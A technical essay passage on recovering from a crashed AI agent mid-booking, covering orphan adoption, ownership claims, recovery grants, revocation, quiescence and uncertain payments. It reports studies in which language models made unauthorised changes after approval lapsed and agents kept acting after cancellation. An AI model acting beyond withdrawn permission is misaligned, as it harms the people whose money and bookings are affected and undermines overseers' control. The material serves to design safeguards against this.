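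The saga as a whole needs its own deadline, early enough to leave time before 18:00, because a scan for overdue steps can miss a half-booked trip. Suppose the payment had to finish by 14:05 and the recovery manager scans every ten minutes. At 14:10 it finds the payment overdue. But if the orchestrator had died after the hotel booking and before the payment, no step would have been running, so the scan would have found nothing overdue.

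The pattern also treats late steps the same as failed ones and usually retries both, so Microsoft requires that steps be safe to repeat. If a payment provider ignores idempotency keys, the recovery manager should ask the provider whether the payment went through before retrying it.

### Adopting the orphan

*An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) examines the Contract Net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the winner may subcontract parts to further agents. If an agent dies, its subcontractors keep working on "orphaned" subtasks that no longer serve any purpose.

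The usual remedy was to wait for a deadline and then announce the task again. This left the orphans running. It could also set off a chain of timeouts, because the dead agent's customer would miss its own deadline, and so would that customer's customer. Similarly, if a program gets no reply from the conference trip's orchestrator and starts a new one, it may end up with a second flight and a second hotel room.

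Dellarocas and Klein instead made a separate service responsible for recovery. It polled working agents to check they were alive, and could consult a "notary" that recorded which agent was doing which task for whom. When an agent died, the service immediately told that agent's customer to announce the task again. It also created a proxy for the orphaned subtasks, which looked for a new customer who needed the same results. The researchers compared this with timeouts in a simulation where a single job could occupy 15 agents in a four-level tree, and concluded that the service handled failures substantially better. They also argued that agents can accept a dedicated service's authority to cancel tasks, while one agent lacks that authority over another.

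The simulation applies only partly to the trip. Its tasks only took up time, so killing an orphan lost nothing but its work, whereas killing the booking subagent leaves €1,020 of reservations in place. The proxy also relied on the replacement needing the same subtasks as the dead agent. Dellarocas and Klein considered this reasonable where jobs always divide into the same subtasks, but an AI orchestrator that plans from scratch may choose another hotel. Later work on multi-agent systems applied the same separation to compensation. A layer beneath the agents logged their actions and handled undoing delegated tasks, so developers didn't have to write this into every agent.

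Jido has an explicit procedure for giving an orphaned child a new parent. If the policy lets the child keep running and notifies it when its parent dies, the child receives a signal that says which parent died and why. The child can then mark itself as an orphan, announce this on an outside channel and wait for a replacement orchestrator to adopt it by name. Jido checks that the child is alive and has no other parent, then connects the two so that the child's reports reach a parent again. If the new parent dies, the procedure starts over.

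All of this happens between running processes. Jido's record of which child belongs to which parent disappears when the Jido system stops, and a dead child process can't be adopted. If one machine failure stops both the orchestrator and the subagent, the replacement has to take over the saga from the log.

OpenClaw keeps the subagent's conversation on disk, so a parent can read the transcript, send the old subagent a new message, or start a replacement after confirming that the old one has stopped. Continuing the conversation doesn't repeat the interrupted command.

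The orphan is more useful if it starts no new steps, writes what it knows to the log and waits for a new owner than if it handles the recovery itself. It has the booking references, and if the payment provider replies at 14:02, the reply will probably go to the orphan. But it was told to book a trip, so without other guidance it is likely to carry on booking.

### Services that cancel unless someone confirms

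An outside service can clean up without any knowledge of the saga if the agent reserves first and buys later. This arrangement is called Try-Confirm/Cancel. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, describe a version for web services, using a journey with two airlines:

1. *Try.* The client asks each airline for a seat. Each returns a web address for the reservation and the time at which it expires.
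2. *Confirm.* Once the client has every seat it needs, a coordinator sends a confirmation to each address.
3. *Cancel.* If a seat is unavailable, the client cancels the reservations it already has. An airline that receives neither message by the expiry time cancels its reservation on its own.

If the client crashes before the confirmations begin, every reservation lapses, leaving nothing booked. The outside service is therefore the only one of the six candidates that needs no log, successor or notice of the crash. If the flight and hotel had been holds that expired at 14:30, the orchestrator's failure at 14:00 would have left no ticket or cancellation fee once they expired. But the bookings in the example are already final, so they don't lapse.

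The risk moves to the confirmation step. Suppose the coordinator confirms the flight and then crashes. It has logged the addresses, so after a restart it can send the remaining confirmations, and repeating one has no further effect. The hotel accepts if the coordinator is back by 14:20, but at 14:40 it reports that the reservation no longer exists, and the traveller has a flight but no room. Pardon and Pautasso leave such mixed outcomes to a person, who gets a list of the reservations the coordinator managed to confirm. The coordinator can make these outcomes rarer by refusing to start confirming when any reservation is close to expiry.

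Services have their own reasons to recover from a vanished customer. They can't sell a reserved seat to anyone else, and *Building on Quicksand* (2009) describes how a reseller could tie up the best seats, sell some at a profit and release the rest at no cost. The ticket system in its example moves each seat through a series of states and puts a clean-up request in a durable queue for seats that a buyer abandons halfway through a purchase.

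Oracle's MicroTx software supports Try-Confirm/Cancel. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes the same three kinds of web request that Pardon and Pautasso use. But a client can't use the protocol with a hotel that sells only final bookings.

OASIS's *Web Services Business Activity* (2006), an older standard for long-running business processes, specifies how services and a coordinator agree on an outcome when completed work may need compensation. In one of its two protocols, the participating service decides when its part of the work is complete, and in the other the coordinator tells it. In both, the service relies on the coordinator to learn whether to keep the completed work or compensate it. Unlike a hold, which lapses if no message arrives, a completed booking under this standard stays in place until a coordinator returns.

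### The human operator

Most of these designs rely on a person when automatic recovery keeps failing. Microsoft's supervisor alerts an operator after repeated failures, and Temporal recommends an alert when a compensation keeps failing. In OpenClaw, an operator can resume an interrupted subagent that automatic recovery no longer retries, after checking that the parent hasn't replaced the subagent's work.

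A human operator can do things for which no tool exists, such as asking the traveller whether the trip still matters or calling the hotel to ask it to waive the €60. But people are slow, and they may have less information about the job than any of the programs. A useful alert would state that trip-88 stopped at 14:00, that cancelling flight K7Q2MX is free until 18:00, and that nobody knows whether the conference received its €300. If the alert read only "agent run failed", the operator would have to search through transcripts for these details.

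The operator can fail too, usually by not seeing the alert. If nobody responds by 16:00, it should go to someone else. Even then the deadline may pass without an answer, so a human operator works better as the last resort than as the only way to start the recovery.

### Why only one party may own the recovery

When several candidates can start the recovery, two may start at once. Suppose that at 14:10 a recovery manager decides to undo the trip while the orphaned subagent is still finishing it. Each then acts correctly on the information it has. The recovery manager cancels the flight and the hotel, while the subagent, whose context still shows both as booked, pays the conference fee and emails the host to say the traveller is coming.

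Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because cancelling a hotel and announcing a visit are different requests with different keys. The recovery needs a single owner that decides on a direction and is the only party to act on it. The orphan can still supply the payment provider's reply, and the operator can supply the traveller's wishes.

Existing systems enforce this in different ways. Jido requires explicit adoption instead of automatically reconnecting children when a parent restarts, to avoid accidental dual ownership. In OpenClaw, the start-up routine that repairs orphaned sessions skips any session that already belongs to the main recovery process. Microsoft's workers write their identifier into an order's lock field before they start work on the order.

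The write that transfers ownership has to be atomic. Suppose two recovery managers, R1 and R2, both read in the log that the dead orchestrator O-5 owns the trip. If each then writes its own name in a separate operation, both may proceed as the new owner. It is safer to use a single database command that sets the owner to R1 only if it is still O-5, which programmers call a compare-and-swap. The database runs these commands one at a time, so if R1's runs first, R2's fails because the owner is no longer O-5. This determines which manager acts, but not whether that manager has the right to cancel the traveller's flight.

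Khan measured what happens without such a claim. In LangGraph, a run can pause until a person approves the next step, and a process then resumes it with the answer. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at the same moment. With sixteen processes, the approved effect happened sixteen times in all ten repetitions, on both databases tested. Across 400 trials that varied the number of processes and slightly varied their arrival times, the effect happened 2,628 times instead of 400. If the approved step were the conference payment, and the provider ignored idempotency keys, sixteen processes would pay €4,800.

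Duplicate runs could start for about as long as the approved step took to run, so the processes didn't have to arrive at exactly the same moment. When the step took two seconds, four processes arriving up to a second apart all ran it. A step that waits for a language model or a payment provider can easily take that long. The duplicates also appeared when the two processes ran on different machines. LangGraph's saved state afterwards showed only one outcome, so a successor reading it would have had no sign of the extra effects.

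Khan's first repair required a process to claim the run before LangGraph saved the answer. It failed because LangGraph saves the answer while the approved step is already running, so the losing process was refused only after the effect had happened. In the second version, a process claims the run earlier, when it reads the paused run from the shared database. Each process tries to insert the same unique entry, and the database accepts only one. The effect then happened exactly once in each of the ten repetitions on each database, and the losing process stopped before it ran any step. The repair also worked in all ten trials with two machines, though Khan didn't test it with a network failure between them.

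LangGraph makes the claim in the same operation it uses to inspect or resume a run, so a monitoring tool that only looks at a paused run can take the claim by accident. Khan therefore made the repair optional and added a setting for inspection-only reads. A saga log can avoid the problem by making the claim a separate command that a successor must issue before its first action.

The new owner can also crash, and a permanent claim would then block everyone else. To prevent this, Microsoft's records include a deadline, after which the supervisor clears the lock. But crash detection only infers from missing signals that a process has died, and the old owner may just have been slow. Microsoft says code that overruns its deadline should stop without sending even an error message, because another copy may already be doing the work. Frozen code can't check the time until it resumes, so some systems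 add fencing, which makes the log or the outside service reject requests from a replaced owner.

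## Whether the recovering party may undo the work

A refund or cancellation is a new request to an outside company, so the sender needs permission, just as the subagent needed permission to book. A recovery manager that claimed the conference trip at 14:10 may have the hotel's booking number but not permission to use it.

Revoking an orphaned subagent's credentials, the usual response to a failed agent, can make its work harder to undo. It stops the subagent from paying the conference fee twice or emailing the host. But if those credentials were the only way into the hotel's booking system, it also prevents the recovering party from cancelling the booking. In some designs, the subagent loses its authority automatically. *Always-On Agents* describes a protocol in which a child agent's authority expires within a bounded time once its parent stops signaling that it is running.

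Revocation also has a limited effect, which depends on how far each operation has got (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). It blocks the unsent email, but it can't recall the payment request that went out at 13:58 without the payment provider's cooperation. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that revocation ends new uses of authority but does not erase an accepted purchase, a promise or a remote action whose result is uncertain. The traveller therefore still has a €600 hotel booking, and possibly no agent with the authority to cancel it for €60.

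### Four answers, tried on the hotel booking

The simplest policy is to revoke every credential and leave the recovery to a person. The orphan can do no more damage with those credentials, and an operator can ring the hotel and cancel the room for €60. But waiting for a person can raise the cost. If the operator gets to it at 20:00, the hotel still costs €60, but the flight now costs €120. The operator also needs authority to cancel, and the hotel may refuse to discuss the booking with an employee of the company that runs the agents instead of the traveller.

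At the other extreme, the subagent keeps its full grant. It has the booking number and can cancel the room within seconds, but it can also book a different one, and agents seem to be poor judges of when their permission has ended. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five language models tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service's records. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held, and one of these changed partway through. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, they made it in 1 and 0, although two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still made it in 10 and 15. A tool for checking the status mainly helped the model that used it more often. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes,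 while Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22. An orphan would probably get no notice, since the agent that would have told it is gone.

Asking the traveller for fresh approval should give the best decision, because only the traveller knows whether the trip still matters. But if the traveller is in a meeting until 19:00, waiting for an answer costs €120. Answering separate questions is also tiresome. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly scoped request, so the traveller could answer once for the flight, the hotel and the conference fee.

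The remaining option is a narrow recovery grant. Before the first booking, the traveller authorises a recovery manager only to cancel what the saga log lists for this trip, up to a limit on fees. At 14:10 the manager can cancel the hotel for €60 without waiting for anyone. It has its own credentials, so it can do this even if the subagent's have been revoked. This looks like the best default for cheap cancellations, with the traveller deciding about expensive ones and an operator as the last resort. However, the manager could still cancel a room the traveller wanted to keep.

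### Writing the recovery grant

For the conference trip, the terms might be these:

| Term | Recovery grant for trip-88 |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The traveller, before the first booking |
| Holder | Whichever recovery manager owns trip-88 |
| Start | When the log marks the saga as abandoned |
| Permitted | Cancelling or refunding effects listed under trip-88 |
| Fee limit | €100 in total |
| Not permitted | New bookings, new payments, messages to other people |
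| End | After 48 hours, or when the traveller withdraws it |

Under these terms, the manager can cancel both the flight and the hotel at 14:10 for €60. At 18:05, cancelling both would cost €180, so it could cancel the hotel but would have to ask about the flight.

The traveller can't approve cancelling a particular booking in advance, because the booking doesn't exist yet, so the grant has to be a general rule. Santos-Grueiro accepts such rules provided the service that issues permissions derives a specific permission for each exact action. For the hotel, that service would find the booking in the log, compare the current fee with what is left of the €100, and issue permission to cancel only that booking.

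*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested a stricter form of advance approval. The user approves a closed list of effects, and a gateway that holds the credentials refuses everything else. With an attacker in full control of the agent, the gateway blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. However, requiring an exact list lowered performance on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. The drop should be smaller for recovery, because the log already contains the exact compensations, while nobody can list in advance everything a working agent will need.

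The limits can also fail to reach the hotel. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, but the system turns this into general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly, but would still deliver anything to anyone because the permission is too broad. A hotel that issues one login for both booking and cancelling creates the same problem. In that case, a gateway has to hold the login and enforce the fee limit, and the recovery manager must have no other way to reach the hotel.

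There is little evidence on how well any such grant would work. Of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents*, 27 have a rollback mechanism, but these mechanisms do three different things: revert an agent's own stored facts, compensate a half-finished workflow, or undo an effect in an outside system, which is the rarest according to the survey. None of the works reports the success rate or overhead of recovery. The survey also found no benchmark that scores the rollback of a tool's effects after the authority behind them has lapsed, which is the problem when someone revokes an orphan's credentials before cleaning up. The counts are a scoping estimate, but the searches deliberately favoured work on rollback and authority, so a broader sample would probably look no better.

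### Checking permission at the moment of the effect

Suppose the manager checks its grant at 14:10 and sends the hotel cancellation at 14:12. At 14:11 the traveller decides to keep the room and withdraws the grant. The manager's earlier check was correct, but the cancellation goes out without permission. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check at the point where the effect becomes permanent, in the same indivisible operation, so that nothing can change in between. At that point a single justification has to supply five things, which for the hotel might be:

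- a live grant: the traveller has not withdrawn permission;
- current premises: the cancellation fee is still €60;
- completed dependencies: the log has marked the saga as abandoned;
- an exact match: the permission covers cancelling this booking and no other;
- an eligible path: the manager sending the request still owns the recovery.

Checking the five separately can allow an action that no single approval supports. Suppose the traveller approves a cancellation at €60, the hotel raises its fee to €90, and the traveller approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second is for the current fee. A program that looks for any live approval and any approval with the right fee finds both, and cancels for €90, which nobody now approves. Santos-Grueiro gives an example of the same problem with successive versions of a ticket, and solves it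 by requiring every item to belong to the same justification. Under this rule, the agent may still cancel if the traveller's employer has separately given a complete approval at €90.

Approval errors of this kind occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had agreed to run it.

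Tests that measure only task success can miss agents that act after their permission is withdrawn. In three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes customer service for a shop, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to an account or order. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all three tasks. The benchmark's scorer gave them full credit every time because it checks only the final state of the database.

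The hotel and the service that stores the traveller's approvals are separate systems, so one indivisible operation can't cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action, and the hotel's system uses it up as it cancels. If the traveller withdraws approval, an unused permission still works until it expires. If the permission lasts for τ and every clock is within ε of the true time, the hotel can act on it at most τ + 2ε after its issue. With a five-minute permission and clocks accurate to a second, the traveller could change their mind and still lose the room up to five minutes and two seconds after the service issued the permission.

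Few hotels, if any, accept permissions of this kind, so the gateway is the last practical place to check them. When a provider can't take part in the check but can recognise repeated requests, AID-Guard uses a single database transaction to recheck the grant and record the request as submitted. Withdrawing the grant stops the request only if it happens before that transaction.

### When the delegator's own grant has ended

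An agent often receives its permission through a chain of people and programs, and someone in the chain may lose theirs. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules an authorised data export. Before the export runs, the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission depended entirely on that grant, but it may if the organisation had also authorised the agent independently. Before the revocation, the agent's current permissions are the same in both cases.

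For the trip, the traveller should therefore issue the recovery grant directly, so that it stays valid if the orchestrator's grant is revoked. If the orchestrator instead passes part of its own authority to the recovery manager, revoking the orchestrator's grant also ends the manager's, just when it is needed.

The authorisation records also have to show who granted what to whom, because a list of current permissions can't settle such cases. Choi and colleagues prove how much the list leaves out. Suppose an organisation authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. Any agent may also have a shortcut, a direct grant from someone further up the chain, and there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. Adding one changes nobody's current permissions, but it can decide whether an agent keeps its permission after other grants have ended. With ten agents there are 45 possible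 shortcuts, and so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, sets of grants that give the same permissions now but may give different ones later. Recording which shortcuts exist takes only 45 bits, but a summary can easily leave them out.

A language model can't reconstruct what the summary omitted. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that needed opposite answers, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both right. Three models solved none of the 16 pairs from a short extract of the events, and the fourth solved two. When the extract came with a trusted decision to allow or deny the request, every model solved 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from the extract, which was identical for both cases in each pair.

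In a related test, two models solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs when they kept their own running notes of grants and revocations, and 94 and 88 when they received an exact record. A service that keeps the full record should therefore decide whether a recovery agent may undo the work.

A gate outside the model should then enforce the decision. In 128 runs without a gate, a model attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In a separate 128 runs with a gate, the model's judgement was no better and it again attempted eight, but none took effect.

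### What a replacement agent takes over

A replacement orchestrator can learn about the trip from the saga log and the subagent's transcript, but reading them doesn't give it the old orchestrator's permissions. If it did, any backup or debugging tool that could read the log would be entitled to cancel the traveller's hotel. Wang and colleagues distinguish a role, such as booking travel for this traveller, from the software that carries it out, and specify that a change of software does not automatically transfer authority or obligations.

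The log's instruction to cancel the booking isn't permission either. Zhou and Zhang separate information that guides a decision from the authority to make it. An agent can take an approved recipient's address from a trusted directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in someone else doesn't make that person an approved recipient. Similarly, the replacement can learn from the log how to cancel the room, but it needs a grant in its own name to do so. When the issuer provides that grant, it should also end the old orchestrator's grant and revoke any copied login, because the login might well work at the hotel.

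Wang and colleagues write that, in the meantime, a system can allow or deny an action, hold it until a deadline, or escalate it to someone with the authority to decide. A replacement whose grant nobody can confirm would have to escalate the hotel cancellation to the traveller and pass a fresh check before acting.

The trip's commitments remain in force even when agents are replaced. The hotel made its agreement with the traveller, through an agent, so the room stays booked. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a job counts as fulfilled only if someone has met its obligations or validly transferred them, and all essential facts, such as what happened to the €300, are known.

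### Counting a payment that may have happened

A grant often includes a spending limit, and the unanswered conference payment makes it unclear how much of the limit is left. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a system can overspend if it treats a timeout as a refund. A user authorises two payments, and a coordinator allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program declares A dead and returns its allowance, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents have made three payments under a limit of two.

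Suppose the traveller set a limit of €1,400. The flight and the hotel have used €1,020 and the conference payment may have used €300, so €80 is left. If the system returned the €300 to the budget after a timeout, a replacement agent would have €380 available and could pay the fee again. Total spending might then reach €1,620.

Zhu and Wang instead keep the amount charged until one of three things happens: the provider confirms the payment, it proves that the payment neither happened nor can still happen, or the system writes the allowance off permanently. Every euro of the original limit is always in exactly one category:

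available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one agent's allowance to another's. Reserved money is for a request that hasn't gone out yet, and quarantined money may or may not have been spent. At 14:00 the trip's account is 80 + 0 + 0 + 300 + 1,020 + 0 = 1,400.

Tong and colleagues apply the same principle to permission. While the outcome of a payment is unknown, AID-Guard won't authorise a replacement. Once there is proof that the payment had no effect and can't arrive late, the gateway either releases the reserved amount or allows exactly one new attempt. Trials with two online services, one of them the payment company Stripe, produced no duplicates in 40 runs that closed off one request before sending another, 30 races between confirming and cancelling a Stripe payment, or 10 recoveries from a crash.

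This caution leaves some money unusable, and Zhou and Zhang note that holding an allowance indefinitely can block useful work. It can also block the recovery. If the traveller had set a strict limit of €1,320, the exact price of the trip, the manager could not pay the hotel's €60 cancellation fee to save €540. The traveller should therefore set aside the €100 in the recovery grant as a separate sum before the first booking.

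## Stopping further effects and finding out what happened

At 14:10 the recovery manager owns trip-88 and has permission to cancel what the log lists. It could cancel the hotel at once, but the orphaned subagent may still be running. If the subagent still has instructions to book a trip, it may well respond to the missing hotel room by booking another. The traveller would then pay €60 for the cancelled room and still have a room booked, while the manager's list showed the hotel as cancelled.

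Compensations reverse only the effects that exist when they run, so they miss any that occur later, whether from an agent that is still running or from a request queued before the crash. The recovery manager therefore has to prevent new effects before it checks which ones have occurred. If it checks too early, the payment provider may have no record of a payment whose request is still on its way.

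The manager can do this one service at a time, so it need not miss the 18:00 deadline. It can cancel the flight as soon as nothing can book another seat in the traveller's name.

### A cancellation is only a request

MCP connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to other agents. Both protocols have a cancel command, but neither command guarantees that the work stops.

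Under the current MCP revision, from July 2026, a server that receives a cancellation should stop working on the request and send no response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server may ignore the message if the request is unknown, can't be cancelled or has already finished by the time the cancellation arrives. The sender may receive no response in any of these cases, and then it can't tell whether a payment server stopped in time or had already charged €300.

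An agent can also cancel a request by accident. When it calls a remote server over HTTP, closing the connection that carries the response counts as a cancellation, so the request is also cancelled if the calling process crashes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server should then stop "as soon as practical", which could be before the charge or just after it. The client should also cancel a request that times out, so a slow payment can end with an unknown outcome even when the provider is not at fault.

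Earlier revisions of the Model Context Protocol let a client reconnect to a broken response stream and collect the messages it had missed. The new revision removes this feature, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and a client that loses the stream has to resend the request under a new request ID. Resending a payment request risks a second charge. The request ID can't serve as the idempotency key because it changes with each attempt.

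The same revision moved tasks, MCP's durable handles for long-running calls, into an official extension. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed".

Several other rules of the extension matter to a successor:

- The client may delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That is harmless for an abandoned search, but for a payment it could destroy the best evidence.
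- The extension has no command for listing tasks, so a successor without the handle can't find the task.
- The server may discard a task after a set lifetime. In one of the specification's examples this is one minute, and a manager that arrives at 14:10 would be too late for a request sent at 13:58.
- "Completed" includes calls in which the tool returned an error, so the manager has to read the result as well as the status. "Cancelled" means that the request ended before completion, which leaves open whether the server had already charged the card.

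The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents that work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work, so whoever cancels a task may see its status but not the bookings made for it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that the specification provides for an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. The other agent can often discard a task it has not yet accepted, but once it has started work, it may have queued jobs or passed credentials on to others.

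Documentation for products that support A2A matches this reading. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as cooperative, and if the agent has already finished, the command returns the task's final state unchanged. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel operation, a developer should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but that doesn't rule out further effects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found the same weakness in the stop commands of widely used agent frameworks, where effects still occurred after cancellation.

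### Root-scoped quiescence

In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent's work continues after a controller appears to have stopped it. The agent works under grant A. Before the shutdown, it puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker isn't a good solution, because it may also be doing legitimate work under another grant, B.

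Zhu and Wang's solution is a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which the permissions of agents, tokens and queued jobs derive. For the trip, it is the traveller's grant to the orchestrator, O-5. The system is quiescent with respect to that root when nothing more can take effect under it and there is a record of whatever was still open at the shutdown. The procedure has four steps:

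1. *Retire the old authority.* A single durable write ends the current version of the grant. From then on, no agent can use it to issue new permissions or widen existing ones. The same write fixes the list of services and channels to check, and the list of messages already sent under the grant. Permissions already in circulation still work at this point.
2. *Block it at each service.* Each service installs a fence that rejects any later request relying on the retired version. The services don't have to agree on the time, because each uses the order of its own log to decide which requests came before its fence. It then issues a receipt for each open request that it had accepted by then.
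3. *Account for messages in transit.* Two services can each report truthfully that they have no work left while a message is travelling from one to the other. Every message therefore has its own identifier and must end in exactly one way: a known task accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would give the right total.
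4. *Report the result.* The verdict is "quiescent" if all the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" if there is a known way for the old grant to cause an effect, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. A known open path takes priority over gaps elsewhere. Running out of time never turns a missing answer into "quiescent".

On the conference trip, the verdict depends on what the recovery manager finds:

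| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every service blocks the old grant, and every open request has a receipt, a rejection or an expiry | Quiescent |
| The email to the host is in a queue whose mail server still accepts the old grant | Not quiescent |
| Everything else is settled, but nobody can establish whether the payment provider accepted the request of 13:58 | Indeterminate |

The shared worker in the example may finish a job if grant B alone is sufficient for it. The system has to switch the job from A to B atomically, without changing what the job does. If the job needs both grants, it can't continue once A has ended. The fences don't stop the recovery manager either, because its grant comes directly from the traveller and not through O-5.

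Even a quiescent trip still has its flight and hotel bookings to compensate.

They tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcomes registered in advance. In the central cases, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case where the researchers retired the grant but installed no fence. The service rejected the effect in both cases where the grant was retired and a fence was in place. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified. However, no outside provider took part. The service was a program on the same machine, and the effects were entries in a file. The tests therefore support the protocol's logic but not its use with real airlines or hotels.

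The protocol also needs the services to cooperate. Zhu and Wang prove that it never wrongly reports "quiescent", but their proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every service enforces its fence. An airline seems unlikely to install a fence for one traveller's agent. A gateway that all the agents' requests must pass through is a practical substitute. It can block a second hotel booking or the email, which haven't been sent yet, but it can't stop the €300 payment request, which was sent at 13:58.

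### Three ways to get the €300 wrong

The payment either went through or it didn't, and only the sender's knowledge is uncertain. Trofimov and Novikov therefore keep two records apart in their model: what happened in the outside world, and what the runtime has observed of it. They identify three actions that are unsafe while the outcome is unknown, and give each resulting error a name:

| Action | If the charge went through | If it did not |
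|---|---|---|
| Pay again as a new order | The traveller pays €600 for one place (*duplicated effect*, A1) | The traveller has a place |
| Assume that the payment worked | The traveller has a place | The traveller arrives without a registration (*missing committed effect*, A2) |
| Refund €300 without checking | The traveller gets the fee back | The conference refunds money it never received (*orphaned compensation*, A3) |

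Each action gives the right result in one of the two cases, so a quick test may not reveal the problem. A duplicate charge appears on the card statement and can be refunded in this example, but a missing registration may go unnoticed until the traveller reaches the conference desk.

The missing effect in A2 is a payment that the agent had planned. The agent assumed that the payment had worked and declared the job complete. If the agent had known that the payment failed and still declared the job complete, Trofimov and Novikov would treat that as an ordinary programming error, since the provider had supplied all the necessary information.

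They count a blind refund as an error even if the charge did go through. The traveller's account is then correct, but only by luck, and refunding blindly would pay out money wrongly the next time a request failed to arrive. The harm also depends on the type of refund. A provider will probably reject a refund that names a charge it can't find, while a plain transfer of €300 to the traveller would go through.

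The outcome of a distributed database transaction can also be uncertain, but only temporarily, because the participants run a recovery protocol that settles it. An independent payment service runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the service provides a way to resolve it. Waiting, asking or calling in a person does no harm in the meantime.

### Asking, repeating and refunding safely

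Querying the payment provider is the best first step because it changes nothing. The log has no provider reference for the payment, so the recovery manager has to query using the idempotency key (trip-88-T3) or another identifier from the original request. If the provider confirms the charge, the manager stores the reference and can fill in the exact refund command. If the payment is still being processed, the manager queries again later.

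A search by amount and date is less reliable, since it might find a colleague's €300 registration. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) reports a similar mix-up on a platform where agents write software. A correct program failed a test because the test expected one event but also counted events left over from earlier runs of the same job.

Some providers offer no such query but honour idempotency keys. The manager can then repeat the original request exactly, with the same key, trip-88-T3. The provider returns the original confirmation if the charge already went through and otherwise makes the charge now, so the manager ends up with a single charge and proof of it.

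This method needs permission to pay, which the recovery grant for trip-88 excludes, so the traveller would have to approve it. The manager should also check whether the provider keeps a separate set of keys for each account. If it does, it would treat the same key sent from the manager's own account as a new order.

Repeating the request always ends with the fee paid, so it works if the trip is going ahead. If the trip is cancelled, the manager can use the conditional refund already in the log, which pays out only if the provider finds a charge under trip-88-T3. Trofimov and Novikov don't count this as an orphaned compensation, even though the manager sends the command without knowing the outcome, because the decision no longer depends on the manager's guess.

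The check and the refund have to happen together inside the provider's system. If the manager asked first and then sent an unconditional refund, an operator could refund the fee by hand between the two messages, and the traveller might get €600 back.

### A charge that arrives after its refund

Even a refund that checks first can come too early:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:58 | The payment request leaves the subagent and waits in a queue at the provider |
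| 14:11 | The recovery manager sends the conditional refund; the provider finds no charge and refunds nothing |
| 14:12 | The manager records the fee as undone |
| 14:15 | The provider takes the request from its queue and charges €300 |

The provider's answer at 14:11 was correct, but the traveller has now paid for a conference that the log shows as cancelled. Ending the subagent's authority at 14:10 wouldn't have prevented the charge if the provider checked that authority only when the request arrived. A blind refund would have offset the late charge only by chance, and it would have risked paying out €300 for a charge that never came.

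The manager needs to confirm that no charge exists and that none can follow. It can do this in several ways, depending on what the provider supports.

The provider can fence a single payment by closing its key. When it receives the refund command and finds no charge, it marks trip-88-T3 as closed and rejects any later payment under that key.

The original request can also carry an expiry time that the provider enforces. If the request expires at 14:05 and the provider replies at 14:11 that no charge exists, that answer is final, as long as the provider's clock is roughly right and no charge is still in progress.

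If the provider only recognises repeated keys, the manager can repeat the payment request with the same key and then refund the charge. The repeated request at 14:11 either returns the earlier charge or creates one. When the delayed request leaves the queue at 14:15, the provider recognises its key and returns the stored result without charging again. After that, no remaining request can cause a charge. This approach requires permission to pay, a fully refundable fee, and a provider that stores keys for longer than a request can be delayed. The €300 already set aside for the unknown payment is enough, because only one charge can occur.

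If none of these is available, the manager should leave the entry open after the refund attempt and keep checking the account. An MCP cancellation doesn't remove the need for these checks, because the server may ignore it and the manager may never learn whether it worked.

### When the provider offers no way to find out

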